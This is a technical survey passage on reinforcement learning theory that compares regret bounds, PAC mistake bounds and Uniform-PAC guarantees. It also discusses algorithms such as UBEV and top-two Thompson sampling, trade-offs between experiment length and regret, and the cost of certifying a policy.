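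At moderate values of δ, such as 0.05, the o(log(1/δ)) term in PIPS's guarantee may be much larger than the main term, and the theorem leaves its dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps unspecified. The guarantees for MOCA and PERP hold at every δ but contain the large navigation and lower-order terms. For random transitions, no known method has a bound that stays close to the instance-dependent lower bound when both ε and δ take values a user would typically choose.

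## One guarantee that covers both goals

Dann and colleagues propose replacing both regret bounds and PAC mistake bounds with one stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes at every accuracy level ε.

### What each measure misses

Regret adds up the losses V⋆ − V(πₖ), whereas a mistake bound counts the episodes in which the loss exceeds ε. A few simple sequences of losses show that the two can differ widely.

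| Loss in episode k | Regret after K episodes | Mistakes at accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if k is a square number, otherwise 0 | about √K | infinitely many for every ε below 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05K | none for ε of 0.05 or more, infinitely many below that |
| 1/√k | at most 2√K | at most 1/ε² |

*Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives the sequence in the top row. It satisfies a regret bound of order √K, yet the learner makes 1,000 severe mistakes in its first million episodes and continues to make them forever. Dann and colleagues prove that a tighter regret bound would not prevent this, because for any bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some learner satisfies it and still makes infinitely many mistakes. For example, if the loss is 1 when k is a power of two and 0 otherwise, the regret after a million episodes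 is only 20, but the severe mistakes never end.

The middle row shows a learner that loses ε/2 in every episode, with ε = 0.1. It never makes a mistake at that accuracy, but its regret reaches 50,000 after a million episodes. In the bottom row, the losses shrink towards zero, so regret grows slowly and the number of mistakes is finite at every ε, which is the kind of behaviour Uniform-PAC requires.

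### Expected regret and a finite number of mistakes

Asking for both guarantees at once cannot fix these faults. Dann and colleagues' Theorem 1 considers two-armed bandits with rewards of either 0 or 1. It shows that no algorithm can have, on all of them, both a finite PAC mistake bound at small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The same holds for episodic MDPs, which include bandits as a special case.

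The proof compares two bandits, X and Y. In both, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.55. Arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.5 in X and 0.6 in Y.

1. In X, each pull of arm 2 loses 0.05, so it is a mistake at any ε below 0.05. A finite mistake bound means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner pulls arm 2 at most m times in an endless run, for some number m.
2. The same runs can occur in Y. The two bandits differ only in arm 2, and a pull of arm 2 makes a run less likely in Y than in X by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 at worst. In Y, the learner therefore pulls arm 2 at most m times with probability at least (1 − δ) × 0.8ᵐ.
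3. Arm 2 is the better arm in Y, so a learner that gives it up after m pulls loses 0.05 in every other round. Its expected regret after n rounds is at least (1 − δ) × 0.8ᵐ × 0.05 × (n − m), which grows in proportion to n.

The theorem gives little reason to expect this conflict in runs of realistic length. With m = 100 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on regret is only about 10 after a trillion rounds. It exceeds √(2n), the usual worst-case rate for two arms, after about 10²² rounds.

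Theorem 1 also does not contradict the regret-to-PAC conversion. The conversion guarantees the quality of one recommended policy, whereas the theorem is about the number of mistakes in an endless run. He and colleagues point out that the conversion produces a new algorithm, which need not have the original's regret guarantee. If a user plays the recommended policy for ever, the number of mistakes is finite with probability 1 − δ, but in the remaining runs the user may lose more than ε in every later episode. The expected regret can then grow linearly, as the theorem requires.

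Theorem 1 also needs the learner's policy in each round to pick a definite arm, which its proof assumes. Sukenik and Merlis (2026) identified this condition in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*. A policy that picks at random can have a small expected loss while sometimes picking the worse arm. Suppose two arms differ by 0.1 and the learner picks the worse one with probability 1/k in round k. The policy's expected loss is 0.1/k, which exceeds 0.01 only in the first nine rounds. But the learner keeps returning to the worse arm, about 14 times in a million rounds and infinitely often in an endless run, so it can still discover that it misjudged which arm is better.

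In each round, Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible average reward for every arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so its policy is randomised. Sukenik and Merlis show that it has both near-optimal expected regret and a finite mistake bound at every ε, as long as mistakes are defined by the policy's expected loss. The impossibility result therefore applies to deterministic policies, which most algorithms in this literature use.

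### Exploring first and then committing

Finding an ε-optimal policy and then playing it for the rest of the run is called explore then commit. The K^(2/3) regret mentioned earlier for this strategy follows from a short calculation. Suppose exploration takes C/ε² episodes. Each of them loses at most H and each later episode loses at most ε, so when identification succeeds,

Reg(K) ≤ HC/ε² + εK.

The right-hand side is smallest at ε = (2HC/K)^(1/3), where it equals about 1.9 × (HC)^(1/3) × K^(2/3). With H = C = 1 and a million episodes, the best ε is about 0.0126. The learner may lose 6,300 while exploring and 12,600 afterwards, for a total of 18,900.

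Dann and colleagues show that the guarantee alone cannot give a better rate. A learner can satisfy it while losing H in each of the first C/ε² episodes and ε in every later one, so the bound above is nearly exact. A learner that avoids unnecessary losses may do better, but the guarantee is not enough to prove it. The learner also has to know K in advance to choose ε. If ε stays fixed as the run continues, the regret can grow as εK.

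### Limiting mistakes at every accuracy

A learner is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N(ε) ≤ F(ε) for every ε > 0,

where N(ε) is the number of mistakes in an endless run and F is a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). An ordinary mistake bound covers one value of ε, which the user usually has to supply. Uniform-PAC needs no target accuracy, and the same successful runs satisfy the bound at every ε. In those runs the losses converge to zero, because the learner makes its last mistake at each accuracy sooner or later.

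A regret bound follows by integrating over ε. A loss of 0.3 is a mistake at every ε below 0.3, so the range of ε at which it counts as a mistake has length 0.3. Adding this up over the first K episodes gives

Reg(K) = ∫₀ᴴ N_K(ε) dε ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min{K, F(ε)} dε,

where N_K(ε) is the number of mistakes in those episodes. Steier states the bound in this form.

Suppose that F(ε) = C/ε². For ε below √(C/K), the minimum is K, and this part of the integral is K × √(C/K) = √(CK). For larger ε, the minimum is C/ε², and the integral from √(C/K) upwards is at most √(CK) again. The total is therefore at most

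2√(CK),

or 2,000 for C = 1 and a million episodes. The full version, Dann and colleagues' Theorem 3, also allows for logarithms and a term in 1/ε. It bounds regret with high probability rather than in expectation, so it is compatible with Theorem 1.

The integral also shows why explore then commit does worse. A guarantee at a single accuracy ε₀ does not limit the number of losses smaller than ε₀, so for ε below ε₀ the count could be as high as K. The integral is then at most Kε₀ + HC/ε₀², which is the bound for explore then commit.

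### How UBEV achieves it

Most earlier algorithms fail to be Uniform-PAC for one of two reasons. Methods designed for a fixed ε eventually stop improving. Low-regret methods such as UCBVI keep learning, but they use bonuses of about √(ln K/n), where K is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. If the learner stops trying an action, its bonus grows with K because n stays fixed.

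Suppose the learner has tried an action 1,000 times. Ignoring constants, the width is 0.12 after a million episodes and 0.17 after a trillion. If the action's estimate is 0.15 below that of a well-tested rival, the learner will try it again after about six billion episodes. It will keep returning to the action forever, at longer and longer intervals. These returns add little to regret, but each one may be a mistake.

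Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV (upper bounding the expected next state value), uses optimistic planning much like UCBVI's but replaces the width with

φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ))/n),

where ln ln n counts as zero for n below 3. The bonus is φ for the immediate reward and φ times the number of remaining steps for the value of the next state. For 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and δ = 0.1, φ is about 0.12 after 1,000 tries. It stays at 0.12 until the learner tries the action again, however many episodes pass, so the learner can abandon a poor action for good.

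These widths must hold for infinitely many values of n, with a total failure probability of at most δ. One way is to allow a failure probability proportional to δ/n² after n tries, since these add up to a finite total. This gives widths of order √(ln n/n), which would be enough for Uniform-PAC. UBEV uses narrower widths, which shrink as fast as any valid widths can. They come from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from the true value over an endless run.

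With probability at least 1 − δ, UBEV's number of mistakes at every ε is at most

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min{1 + εS²A, S},

up to constants and logarithms. In the same example, S²A is 400. At ε = 0.5 the minimum is 10, so the bound is about a million episodes with the constants and logarithms set to 1. For ε below 1/400, the minimum is less than 2, and the bound exceeds the worst-case lower bound H³SA/ε² only by a factor of H and logarithms. UBEV's regret is of order √(H⁴SAK) in long runs, a factor of √H more than UCBVI's best bound. The true bound on mistakes is much larger than these figures suggest, since the proof has a leading constant of 9,216.

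Dann and colleagues compared UBEV with earlier methods on randomly generated MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, each with 3 actions and 10 steps. UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed essentially only in how fast its widths shrink. Three of the other methods, run with their theoretical settings, would not have updated their policy once in 10 million episodes, even with 5 states. Dann and colleagues therefore shortened those methods' waiting periods by a factor of 1,000 or a million, which voids the methods' guarantees.

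The published curves show one run on one random MDP of each size, though runs with other random seeds gave similar results. These results are good evidence that smaller widths speed up learning, but they cannot test the guarantee that mistakes eventually stop, because every simulation is finite.

### Beyond small tables

UBEV's widths depend on counting visits to each state and action, which doesn't work when the learner rarely sees the same state twice. He et al. extended Uniform-PAC to linear models, in which d numerical features describe each action or state-action pair. The standard optimistic method for linear bandits, OFUL, fits one regression to all past data. Its widths contain the logarithm of the number of rounds, so they have the same flaw as UCBVI's.

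UPAC-OFUL, the bandit algorithm by He and colleagues, sorts the data into levels. A new observation goes into the first level l whose existing data leave an uncertainty above 2⁻ˡ about the chosen action. Each observation reduces the uncertainty, so level l can hold only about d × 4ˡ observations, up to logarithms, however long the run. With d = 10, level 5 holds at most about 10,000. The logarithm in each level's width therefore stops growing. The learner computes an optimistic estimate of an action's reward from each level and uses the lowest.

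Up to logarithmic factors, UPAC-OFUL makes on the order of d²/ε² mistakes and its regret matches OFUL's. FLUTE applies the idea to linear MDPs and makes on the order of d³H⁵/ε² mistakes. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, used similar levels for nonlinear models. Their bounds replace d² with the product of two measures of the model class's complexity. The first, d_K, reflects how many models it takes to approximate the whole class. The second, the eluder dimension d_E, is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier outputs never determine the next one. The bound on the number of mistakes is of order d_K d_E/ε² for bandits and H³d_K d_E/ε² for episodic problems in which the learner models the transitions. In linear models both measures are of order d, so the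 bandit bound is again of order d²/ε².

Bounds for problems with safety constraints are much weaker so far. In *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) count both episodes that lose more than ε in reward and episodes that break a constraint by more than ε. Their bound grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128 instead of the usual 4. They also generalise the integral above to show that if the number of mistakes grows as 1/ε^α, with α above 1, regret grows as K^(1−1/α), which here is K^(6/7). They leave open whether this slow rate comes from their analysis or from a limit on algorithms of this type.

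### When the mistakes happen

Uniform-PAC limits how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that a learner could still play a very bad policy late in a run, such as in a clinical trial that has already collected plenty of data. Their stronger guarantee limits the loss in each round t by a function that shrinks as t grows. The best possible rate is about 1/√t, and a learner that achieves it is also Uniform-PAC.

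Optimistic algorithms can fall short of this rate even with iterated-logarithm widths. Liu and colleagues studied lil'UCB, a bandit algorithm with such widths and a near-optimal Uniform-PAC guarantee. They found two-armed bandits on which it pulls the worse arm so late, at some round t, that the loss in that round is of order t^(−1/4). At round 10,000, ignoring constants, that is a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Methods that eliminate arms achieve the faster rate because they never pull an eliminated arm again.

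For tabular MDPs, Liu and colleagues eliminate whole policies and explore where the transitions are most uncertain, ignoring the real reward. The loss after t episodes is of order √(S³AH⁵/t), up to logarithmic factors. The method is impractical even for quite small MDPs because it has to list every deterministic policy.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoids both optimistic bonuses and lists of policies. It assumes that every policy's Q-values are linear in d known features and that transitions are deterministic, although the starting state may be random. Its algorithm keeps a separate dataset for each accuracy level.

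1. In each state, the algorithm keeps only the actions whose estimated loss is small enough for the current level.
2. If the data do not yet cover one of these actions well, it tries that action. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best.
3. Once the data cover all the remaining actions in a state, it freezes its choice there at that level. Rewards recorded earlier then remain valid estimates of what the current policy earns.

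The number of mistakes is of order d²H⁶/ε², up to logarithms. A simpler version for one fixed ε has a bound of order d²H⁴/ε², so covering every accuracy adds a factor of H². Ke and colleagues attribute this increase to having to preserve each state's best action across all the levels. They found that freezing improved the fixed-accuracy version's results on two standard control tasks, but they did not test the Uniform-PAC version.

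All these guarantees still allow the learner to fail for ever with probability δ. Sukenik and Merlis therefore bound the expected number of mistakes instead. If this number is finite for every ε, the policy's loss converges to zero with probability 1, and a regret bound in expectation follows. Thompson sampling satisfies this condition, making at most on the order of A³/ε² mistakes in expectation on any bandit with A arms. The results so far cover only bandits.

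Sukenik and Merlis also show that a learner can make fewer mistakes if it is given ε. On a fixed bandit, a learner given ε can make on the order of log(1/ε) mistakes in expectation. A learner that covers every accuracy and has low regret on every bandit must make on the order of 1/ε mistakes in expectation for some arbitrarily small values of ε.

### What this means for identification

A mistake bound gives a better guarantee than a regret bound when the learner recommends one of its past policies at random. If at most F of its K policies are worse than ε-optimal, the draw is bad with probability at most F/K. Since F is of order 1/ε², keeping this probability below δ takes on the order of 1/(ε²δ) episodes, up to logarithms. The same draw under a regret bound takes on the order of 1/(ε²δ²), because a regret bound allows many policies to lose only slightly more than ε.

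This is still a worst-case guarantee, and it does not make the learner efficient on each particular problem. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' first example, the poor action a₂ always leads to the rare state s₂, which the best action a₁ reaches in only 1% of episodes. At a gap of 0.01, the learner needs about 30,000 visits to s₂. Every episode that starts with a₂ counts as a mistake for any ε below 1. If the mistake bound is C/ε², a learner with deterministic policies can therefore take a₂ only about C times, however long it runs.

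For UBEV, C is of order H⁴SA, or 96 in this example with constants and logarithms set to 1. The learner would have to wait for a₁ to provide nearly all the other visits, which takes about 3 million episodes, compared with 30,000 by the direct route. A regret bound of order √K, by contrast, allows the number of detours to keep growing. With its actual constants, UBEV's guarantee allows all 30,000 detours here and would force the wait only if the gap were even smaller. In practice UBEV would wait anyway, as other optimistic learners do.

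Replacing optimism with elimination does not remove this limit, because the limit follows from the guarantee itself. For example, Ke and colleagues' algorithm admits only actions with a small estimated loss at its finer levels. Such a filter would exclude a₂ just when the learner needed precise data about s₂. As before, the limit matters only when s₂ does, which here means when ε is below 0.0001.

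## Trading the length of an experiment against reward

Low regret and quick identification can also be the two ends of a scale. The experimenter chooses a point on it by deciding how heavily to penalise a longer experiment. Qin and Russo (2024) developed this view for bandits in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*. Their model suits experiments such as those in which an online company tries several versions of a product on some customers, then gives everyone the version that did best.

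### A price on each trial

In the model, n people arrive one at a time. During the experiment, each person gets one of A treatments, the arms of a bandit, and the experimenter observes a noisy result. The experimenter can stop at any point, and everyone left then gets the same treatment. Each person in the experiment has one cost and each person treated afterwards has another. In Qin and Russo's main example, the total is

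c × (expected length of the experiment) + (expected regret over all n people),

where c is the amount of reward the experimenter would give up to shorten the experiment by one person. The costs can also represent money, or computing time when some arms take longer to simulate.

A wrong final choice can lose up to n times the gap of the chosen arm. To keep the expected loss small, the probability of a wrong choice must be about 1/n. The experiment therefore resembles an identification problem with δ = 1/n, and the factor log(1/δ) in identification bounds becomes log n.

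### The trade-off with two arms

With two arms, the trade-off follows from a short calculation. Suppose that rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, that the gap is Δ, and that a share β of the people in the experiment get the better arm. After t people, the difference between the two observed averages has variance

1/(βt) + 1/((1 − β)t) = 1/(β(1 − β)t).

The Z-statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error, so it is about Δ√(β(1 − β)t). The probability that the worse arm looks better is roughly exp(−Z²/2), which falls to 1/n when Z²/2 reaches ln n. Stopping at that point gives

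length = 2 ln n/(Δ²β(1 − β)) and regret = (1 − β)Δ × length = 2 ln n/(Δβ).

For a given price c, the total cost is lowest when β/(1 − β) = √(1 + Δ/c). The table shows the results for a gap of 0.1 and a population of a million.

| Share β for the better arm | Price c | People in the experiment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | very high | 11,100 | 553 |
| 0.8 | 0.0067 | 17,300 | 345 |
| 0.9 | 0.00125 | 30,700 | 307 |
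| 0.99 | 0.00001 | 279,000 | 279 |

These points lie on the Pareto frontier, where the experimenter cannot shorten the experiment without adding regret. The lowest possible regret is 276, but the experiment's length grows without limit as regret approaches it. Only trials of the worse arm add regret, and even an experimenter who knew the better arm's average exactly would need 2 ln n/Δ² of them. The fastest experiment tests both arms equally, which doubles this number and so has only twice the lowest possible regret.

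### One formula with two limits

For any number of arms, Qin and Russo find the lowest possible cost from a game like the one for exact identification, except that the experimenter tries to get as much information as possible per unit of cost. In large populations, the lowest cost is approximately

ln n × Σᵢ Cᵢ/kl(μᵢ, mᵢ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Cᵢ = c + Δᵢ is the cost of trying arm i once. The value mᵢ is the average of μᵢ and μ⋆, weighted by the number of trials that arm i and the best arm get. This is the best that any method can do if its cost grows more slowly than every power of n on every bandit with a single best arm.

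When c is close to zero, Cᵢ is close to the gap Δᵢ. The best arm gets nearly all the trials, so mᵢ is close to μ⋆, and the formula becomes Lai and Robbins's lower bound on regret. When c is very large, Cᵢ is about the same for every arm. Dividing the formula by c gives the length of the shortest possible experiment, which agrees with the formula Garivier and Kaufmann proved in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016).

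The costs affect only the share of trials that the best arm gets. Once this share is fixed, the evidence against all the other arms should grow at the same rate. For normal rewards, this means that

Δᵢ²/(1/p⋆ + 1/pᵢ)

has the same value for every inferior arm, where p⋆ is the best arm's share and pᵢ is arm i's share. If the evidence against one arm grew faster, a mistake involving that arm would soon be far less likely than a mistake involving another, and the experimenter would do better to move some trials to the other arm. An inferior arm that is expensive to test gets no discount relative to the others, because the experiment cannot safely stop until there is enough evidence against all of them.

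### Top-two Thompson sampling

Top-two Thompson sampling, a small change to Thompson sampling, achieves this balance without solving any equations. It works as follows for each person in the experiment.

1. It draws a plausible average reward for every arm from a distribution based on the data so far. The arm with the highest draw is the leader.
2. It repeats the draws until a different arm comes out highest. That arm is the challenger.
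3. It assigns the leader with probability β and the challenger with probability 1 − β.

With β = 1, top-two Thompson sampling is ordinary Thompson sampling, which almost always plays the best arm once the evidence clearly favours it, and so learns slowly about the others. A lower β makes the algorithm test challengers more often. An arm with strong evidence against it rarely becomes the challenger, so trials shift to arms with weaker evidence against them. PIPS uses the same idea for MDPs.

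An experimenter who has chosen c doesn't need to work out β, because Qin and Russo give a formula that sets the probability of playing the leader from the estimated costs of the two arms and how often each has been played. In the two-arm example with c = 0.0067, this probability settles at β = 0.8, as in the table. Their proof that this version is optimal in large populations assumes normal rewards, distinct averages and bounded costs.

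Qin and Russo simulated a problem with six arms whose averages were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, noise with variance 1, and a population of 100 million. They averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Their large-population formulas give the following values for this problem.

| β | People in the experiment | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.446 | 4,150 | 622 |
| 0.7 | 5,520 | 487 |
| 0.9 | 14,250 | 437 |
| 0.99 | 135,500 | 422 |

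The top row shows the shortest possible experiment. The lowest possible regret is 421. Reducing β from 0.99 to 0.7 shortens the experiment by 96% and adds only 65 to the regret of the whole population.

In the simulation, top-two Thompson sampling needed a much shorter experiment and had much lower regret than epsilon-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average so far and otherwise picks an arm at random. When epsilon-greedy picks at random 40% of the time, it gives each inferior arm about 6.7% of the trials. At β = 0.7, top-two sampling gives 22% to the closest rival and 0.7% to the worst arm. By the same formulas, epsilon-greedy would need about 15,200 people and have a regret of about 3,040.

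Qin and Russo also prove that the trade-off is mild on every bandit with normal rewards of equal variance. For any β of at least 1/3, some method keeps the experiment's length to at most 1/(1 − β) times the shortest possible and its regret to at most 1/β times the lowest possible. At β = 0.5, both are at most twice their minimum.

### How large the population has to be

These results describe what happens as n grows while the gaps stay fixed, so they can be misleading for smaller populations. With two arms, a gap of 0.01 and a population of a million, the shortest experiment would need 1.1 million people. Qin and Russo advise against using the theory when the population is small, experiments are expensive or the arms are nearly equal. It may then be better to choose quickly and accept that the chosen arm could be slightly worse than the best one.

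The formulas also leave out terms that are still large at n = 100 million. In the six-arm simulation, the experiment stopped when every Z-statistic exceeded about 5.9, which corresponds to Z²/2 of about 17. Qin and Russo describe this threshold as heuristic, and the stopping rule in their proofs requires Z²/2 to reach about 63 on this problem. Under that rule, the experiment at β = 0.7 would take about 19,000 people instead of 5,520. The choice of threshold can therefore matter more than moving β between 0.7 and 0.9.

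### Separate intervals for sampling and stopping

An earlier method moves along the same scale by adjusting the bonus in an optimistic algorithm. In *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2018) proposed UCB_α for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The algorithm computes an average and an interval half-width w for each arm. It gives the next user the arm with the highest average + αw, but ends the test when the narrower intervals, average ± w, no longer overlap.

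The difference between the two widths is what allows the test to end. UCB_α keeps the values of average + αw roughly level. If w₁ is the width for the better arm and w₂ the width for the worse one, the averages then differ by α(w₂ − w₁). The test ends when this difference reaches w₁ + w₂, which happens when

w₂/w₁ = (α + 1)/(α − 1).

Widths shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials, so by then the better arm has had ((α + 1)/(α − 1))² times as many trials as the worse one. This ratio is 9 at α = 2 and 441 at α = 1.1. At α = 1 it is infinite, and the test may never end.

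UCB_α does not reach Qin and Russo's frontier. If the observed averages are close to the true ones and the noise has variance 1, then at α = 2 the test takes about 36 log(1/δ)/Δ² trials and incurs a regret of about 3.6 log(1/δ)/Δ. With the same nine-to-one split, a test based on the Z-statistic would take about 22 log(1/δ)/Δ² trials and incur a regret of about 2.2 log(1/δ)/Δ, because the Z-statistic uses the standard error of the difference, which is smaller than the sum of two separate errors. Degenne and colleagues' proven bounds for α = 2 are about five times larger than these estimates for UCB_α, because the bounds must hold with high probability even when the averages are less accurate.

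In their simulations with two normal arms, values of α close to 1 gave lower regret than testing both arms equally, but the tests took longer. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (Yang, 2024) studies the extreme case, in which the learner must identify the best arm with the lowest possible regret before it stops. The number of trials must then grow faster than log(1/δ), which agrees with the two-arm formula as β approaches 1. Yang's algorithm, Double KL-UCB, uses two different confidence bounds and achieves the lowest regret as δ goes to zero.

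### A fixed number of trials

The conflict looks sharper when the number of trials is fixed in advance. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, give the example of a company that can afford 1,000 tests of ten possible vaccines and also wants to protect the participants. They consider all bandits with A arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and a gap of at least Δ between the two best arms. If a method's probability of recommending the wrong arm is at most exp(−φ)/4 on every such bandit, then on at least one of them its regret is at least

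φ(A − 1)/(8Δ).

With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, the regret must be at least 140 for an error probability of 10⁻⁶ and at least 450 for an error probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Identification methods for a fixed number of trials T usually aim for an error probability that falls exponentially in T, which makes both φ and the regret proportional to T. This result gives explicit constants for the lower bound that Bubeck and colleagues proved.

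This is consistent with the mild trade-off that Qin and Russo found. In their model, an error probability of about 1/n is low enough, so φ is about ln n and regret grows only as ln n. The severe conflict arises when an experimenter wants an error probability far below 1/T. If the recommendation affects only about as many people as the experiment did, such a low probability is hardly worth the added regret.

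Zhong and colleagues also propose an algorithm, BoBW-lil'UCB, with a parameter γ that sets the size of its bonuses. Setting γ to (log T)/T gives regret that grows as log T. A much smaller γ gives an error probability that falls exponentially in T, at close to the best possible rate. However, the γ needed for this depends on the gaps, which the experimenter does not know in advance.

Zhong and colleagues compared BoBW-lil'UCB with UCB_α on simulated bandits, film ratings, and data about compounds that might inhibit a protein involved in cancer. BoBW-lil'UCB had an error rate below 1%, and used fewer trials and incurred less regret than UCB_α. The comparison favours BoBW-lil'UCB, though, because it only has to run for a number of trials that they chose and doesn't certify its answer, whereas UCB_α has to gather enough evidence to justify stopping on any bandit. They acknowledge that a completely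 fair comparison is impossible.

### Estimating the size of the difference

An experimenter may also want to estimate how much better one treatment is than another on average (the average treatment effect, or ATE). *Beyond ATE* (2025) adds the error in this estimate to the regret during and after an A/B test. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies the trade-off between regret and estimation error when each option is a combination of arms. The goal in both papers is a design that no other design can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another.

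Estimating every arm accurately conflicts with low regret more than identifying the best arm does, because it requires many trials of clearly bad arms. In the six-arm example at β = 0.7, only about 37 people get the worst arm, and the standard error of its average reward is 0.16. Halving this error would take another 111 people, each of whom would lose 1 unit of reward. This would raise total regret from 487 to about 598 without helping to choose the best arm.

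### Why there is no such frontier for MDPs yet

As of late 2026, no one appears to have proved a comparable frontier for MDPs. Theorists have not fully settled even the two ends of such a frontier. Boone and colleagues leave open how to achieve the best instance-dependent regret in practice, and Kone and Jamieson match the identification bound only as δ goes to zero. The trade-off does not appear in worst-case rates, because the low-regret algorithm of Zamir and colleagues serves both goals.

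The main difficulty is that a learner in an MDP can achieve only the state visit frequencies that some policy produces, whereas a bandit learner can divide its trials among the arms in any way. A policy that reaches an informative state may also lose reward on the way there.

Wagenmaker and colleagues' first example shows how much this can change the trade-off. There, action a₁ earns 1 and leads to the rare state s₂ in 1% of episodes, while a₂ earns nothing and always leads to s₂. Suppose that the learner needs 300 visits to each of s₁ and s₂, and that comparing the two actions there adds 15 to the regret in each state. If it has L episodes in total, the number of times it must take a₂ is

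(300 − 0.01L)/0.99.

With 30,000 episodes, the learner never has to take a₂, and its regret is about 30. If it has only 600 episodes, it has to take a₂ 297 times and its regret is about 327, roughly eleven times as much. In the two-arm bandit, the fastest method had only twice the regret of the slowest.

A learner in this example also cannot keep both length and regret within twice their minimum, although it could in a bandit. Finishing within 1,200 episodes, twice the shortest length, still requires taking a₂ about 291 times. The regret is then about 321, while twice the minimum is only 60. The best choice also changes abruptly with the value placed on time. Each use of a₂ loses 1 unit of reward and saves 99 episodes, so the learner should use a₂ as much as possible if saving an episode is worth more than about 0.01 units of reward, and not at all if it is worth less.

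This calculation assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. In practice it has to learn them too, so it doesn't know at the start which visit frequencies are possible or how much reward each would lose.

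## Whether a regret bound can tell a learner when to stop

A learner may play well in almost every episode and still lack the data to certify that its policy is near-optimal. It can use a regret bound to decide when to stop only if it can calculate that bound in advance.

### Bounds the learner can and cannot calculate

The regret-to-PAC conversion fixes the number of episodes before the run begins. For UCBVI, this number depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. These are all known, so the learner can calculate when to stop without using any data.

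Instance-dependent regret bounds are often much smaller, but converting them in the same way gives a stopping time that depends on the gaps Δ between the best action and the others, which the learner may not know. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that several optimistic algorithms have regret of about log K times the sum of 1/Δ over the suboptimal actions. The conversion needs an average regret of at most εδ. Take two arms whose rewards have normal noise with variance 1, and a learner whose regret is 2 ln K/Δ, about the lowest possible. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, its average regret is low enough after about 7,100 rounds if the gap is 0.5, and after about 43,000 if the gap is 0.1.

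A learner can't safely estimate the gap between the arms' mean rewards from its own data. A few unlucky rewards can make the better arm look much worse, and a low-regret learner then seldom tries that arm again, so the wrong estimate may persist for a long time. The learner needs a stopping rule that accounts for everything it has not yet tested, and this rule may require far more data than the regret bound suggests.

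### Playing well long before proving it

Theorem 4 of *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) shows how large the difference can be. In its MDP, the learner starts at the root of a binary tree of states and moves down to a leaf. At step H − 1, it takes one of A actions at the leaf, all of which lead to the same final state. That state has two actions, with average rewards of Δ and zero. All other rewards in the MDP average zero, and every reward has normal noise of variance 1.

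For regret, this is a two-armed bandit. The path through the tree makes no difference to the reward, so the learner loses something only when it takes the worse final action. A version of UCBVI takes that action at most about 8 ln(2SAHT²)/Δ² times in T episodes. Setting Δ = ε, the theorem states that its average regret falls to εδ after at most

T = (2/(ε²δ)) × (36 ln(2SAH) + 16 ln(17/(ε²δ)) + 9ε²) + 1

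episodes. The size of the MDP enters only through a logarithm.

For identification, the learner has to consider that some leaf action might pay more than the others. There are at least SA/4 of them. By the lower bound for deterministic MDPs from the work on EPRL, the learner must try each one at least ln(1/(4δ))/(4ε²) times on average. It can try only one per episode, so every (ε, δ)-PAC method needs an average of at least

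SA ln(1/(4δ))/(16ε²)

episodes. At ε = δ = 0.1, these formulas come to about 72,000 ln(2SAH) + 312,000 and 5.73 × SA. The table gives the values for episodes of 20 steps.

| SA | Average regret is at most εδ by episode | Episodes that identification needs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 57,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 million | 570,000 |
| 1 million | 1.6 million | 5.7 million |
| 100 million | 1.9 million | 570 million |

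The two formulas cross at an SA of about 250,000 for 10 steps and 280,000 for 100 steps. In smaller problems, the theorem as stated proves no separation at these values of ε and δ, partly because of rounding in the proof. Solving the proof's inequality for T numerically, with 20 steps, lowers the crossing to about 56,000. A smaller δ raises the crossing, because T grows as 1/δ and the identification bound only as log(1/δ). At δ = 0.01, the stated formulas cross at about 810,000.

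In the largest problem in the table, a learner that stopped after 1.9 million episodes would have tried fewer than 8% of the leaf actions, of which there are at least 25 million. Its recommendation would be good on this MDP. But there are other MDPs in which one of the untried actions gives a much higher reward, and the same learner would usually fail on those.

Because Δ = ε, every policy in this MDP is ε-optimal, so a program could recommend any policy without playing an episode and be right. The hundreds of millions of episodes are therefore needed only to certify the answer. The separation does not depend on this choice of Δ. Doubling Δ would make the final action matter and roughly halve T, while the identification bound would stay the same.

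### What a certificate costs

The same difference exists in bandits. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) distinguishes verifiable from unverifiable sample complexity. The verifiable kind is the usual one, in which the learner must stop and declare that its arm is good. The unverifiable kind is the time after which the learner's recommendation stays good, with probability at least 1 − δ, whether or not the learner can tell.

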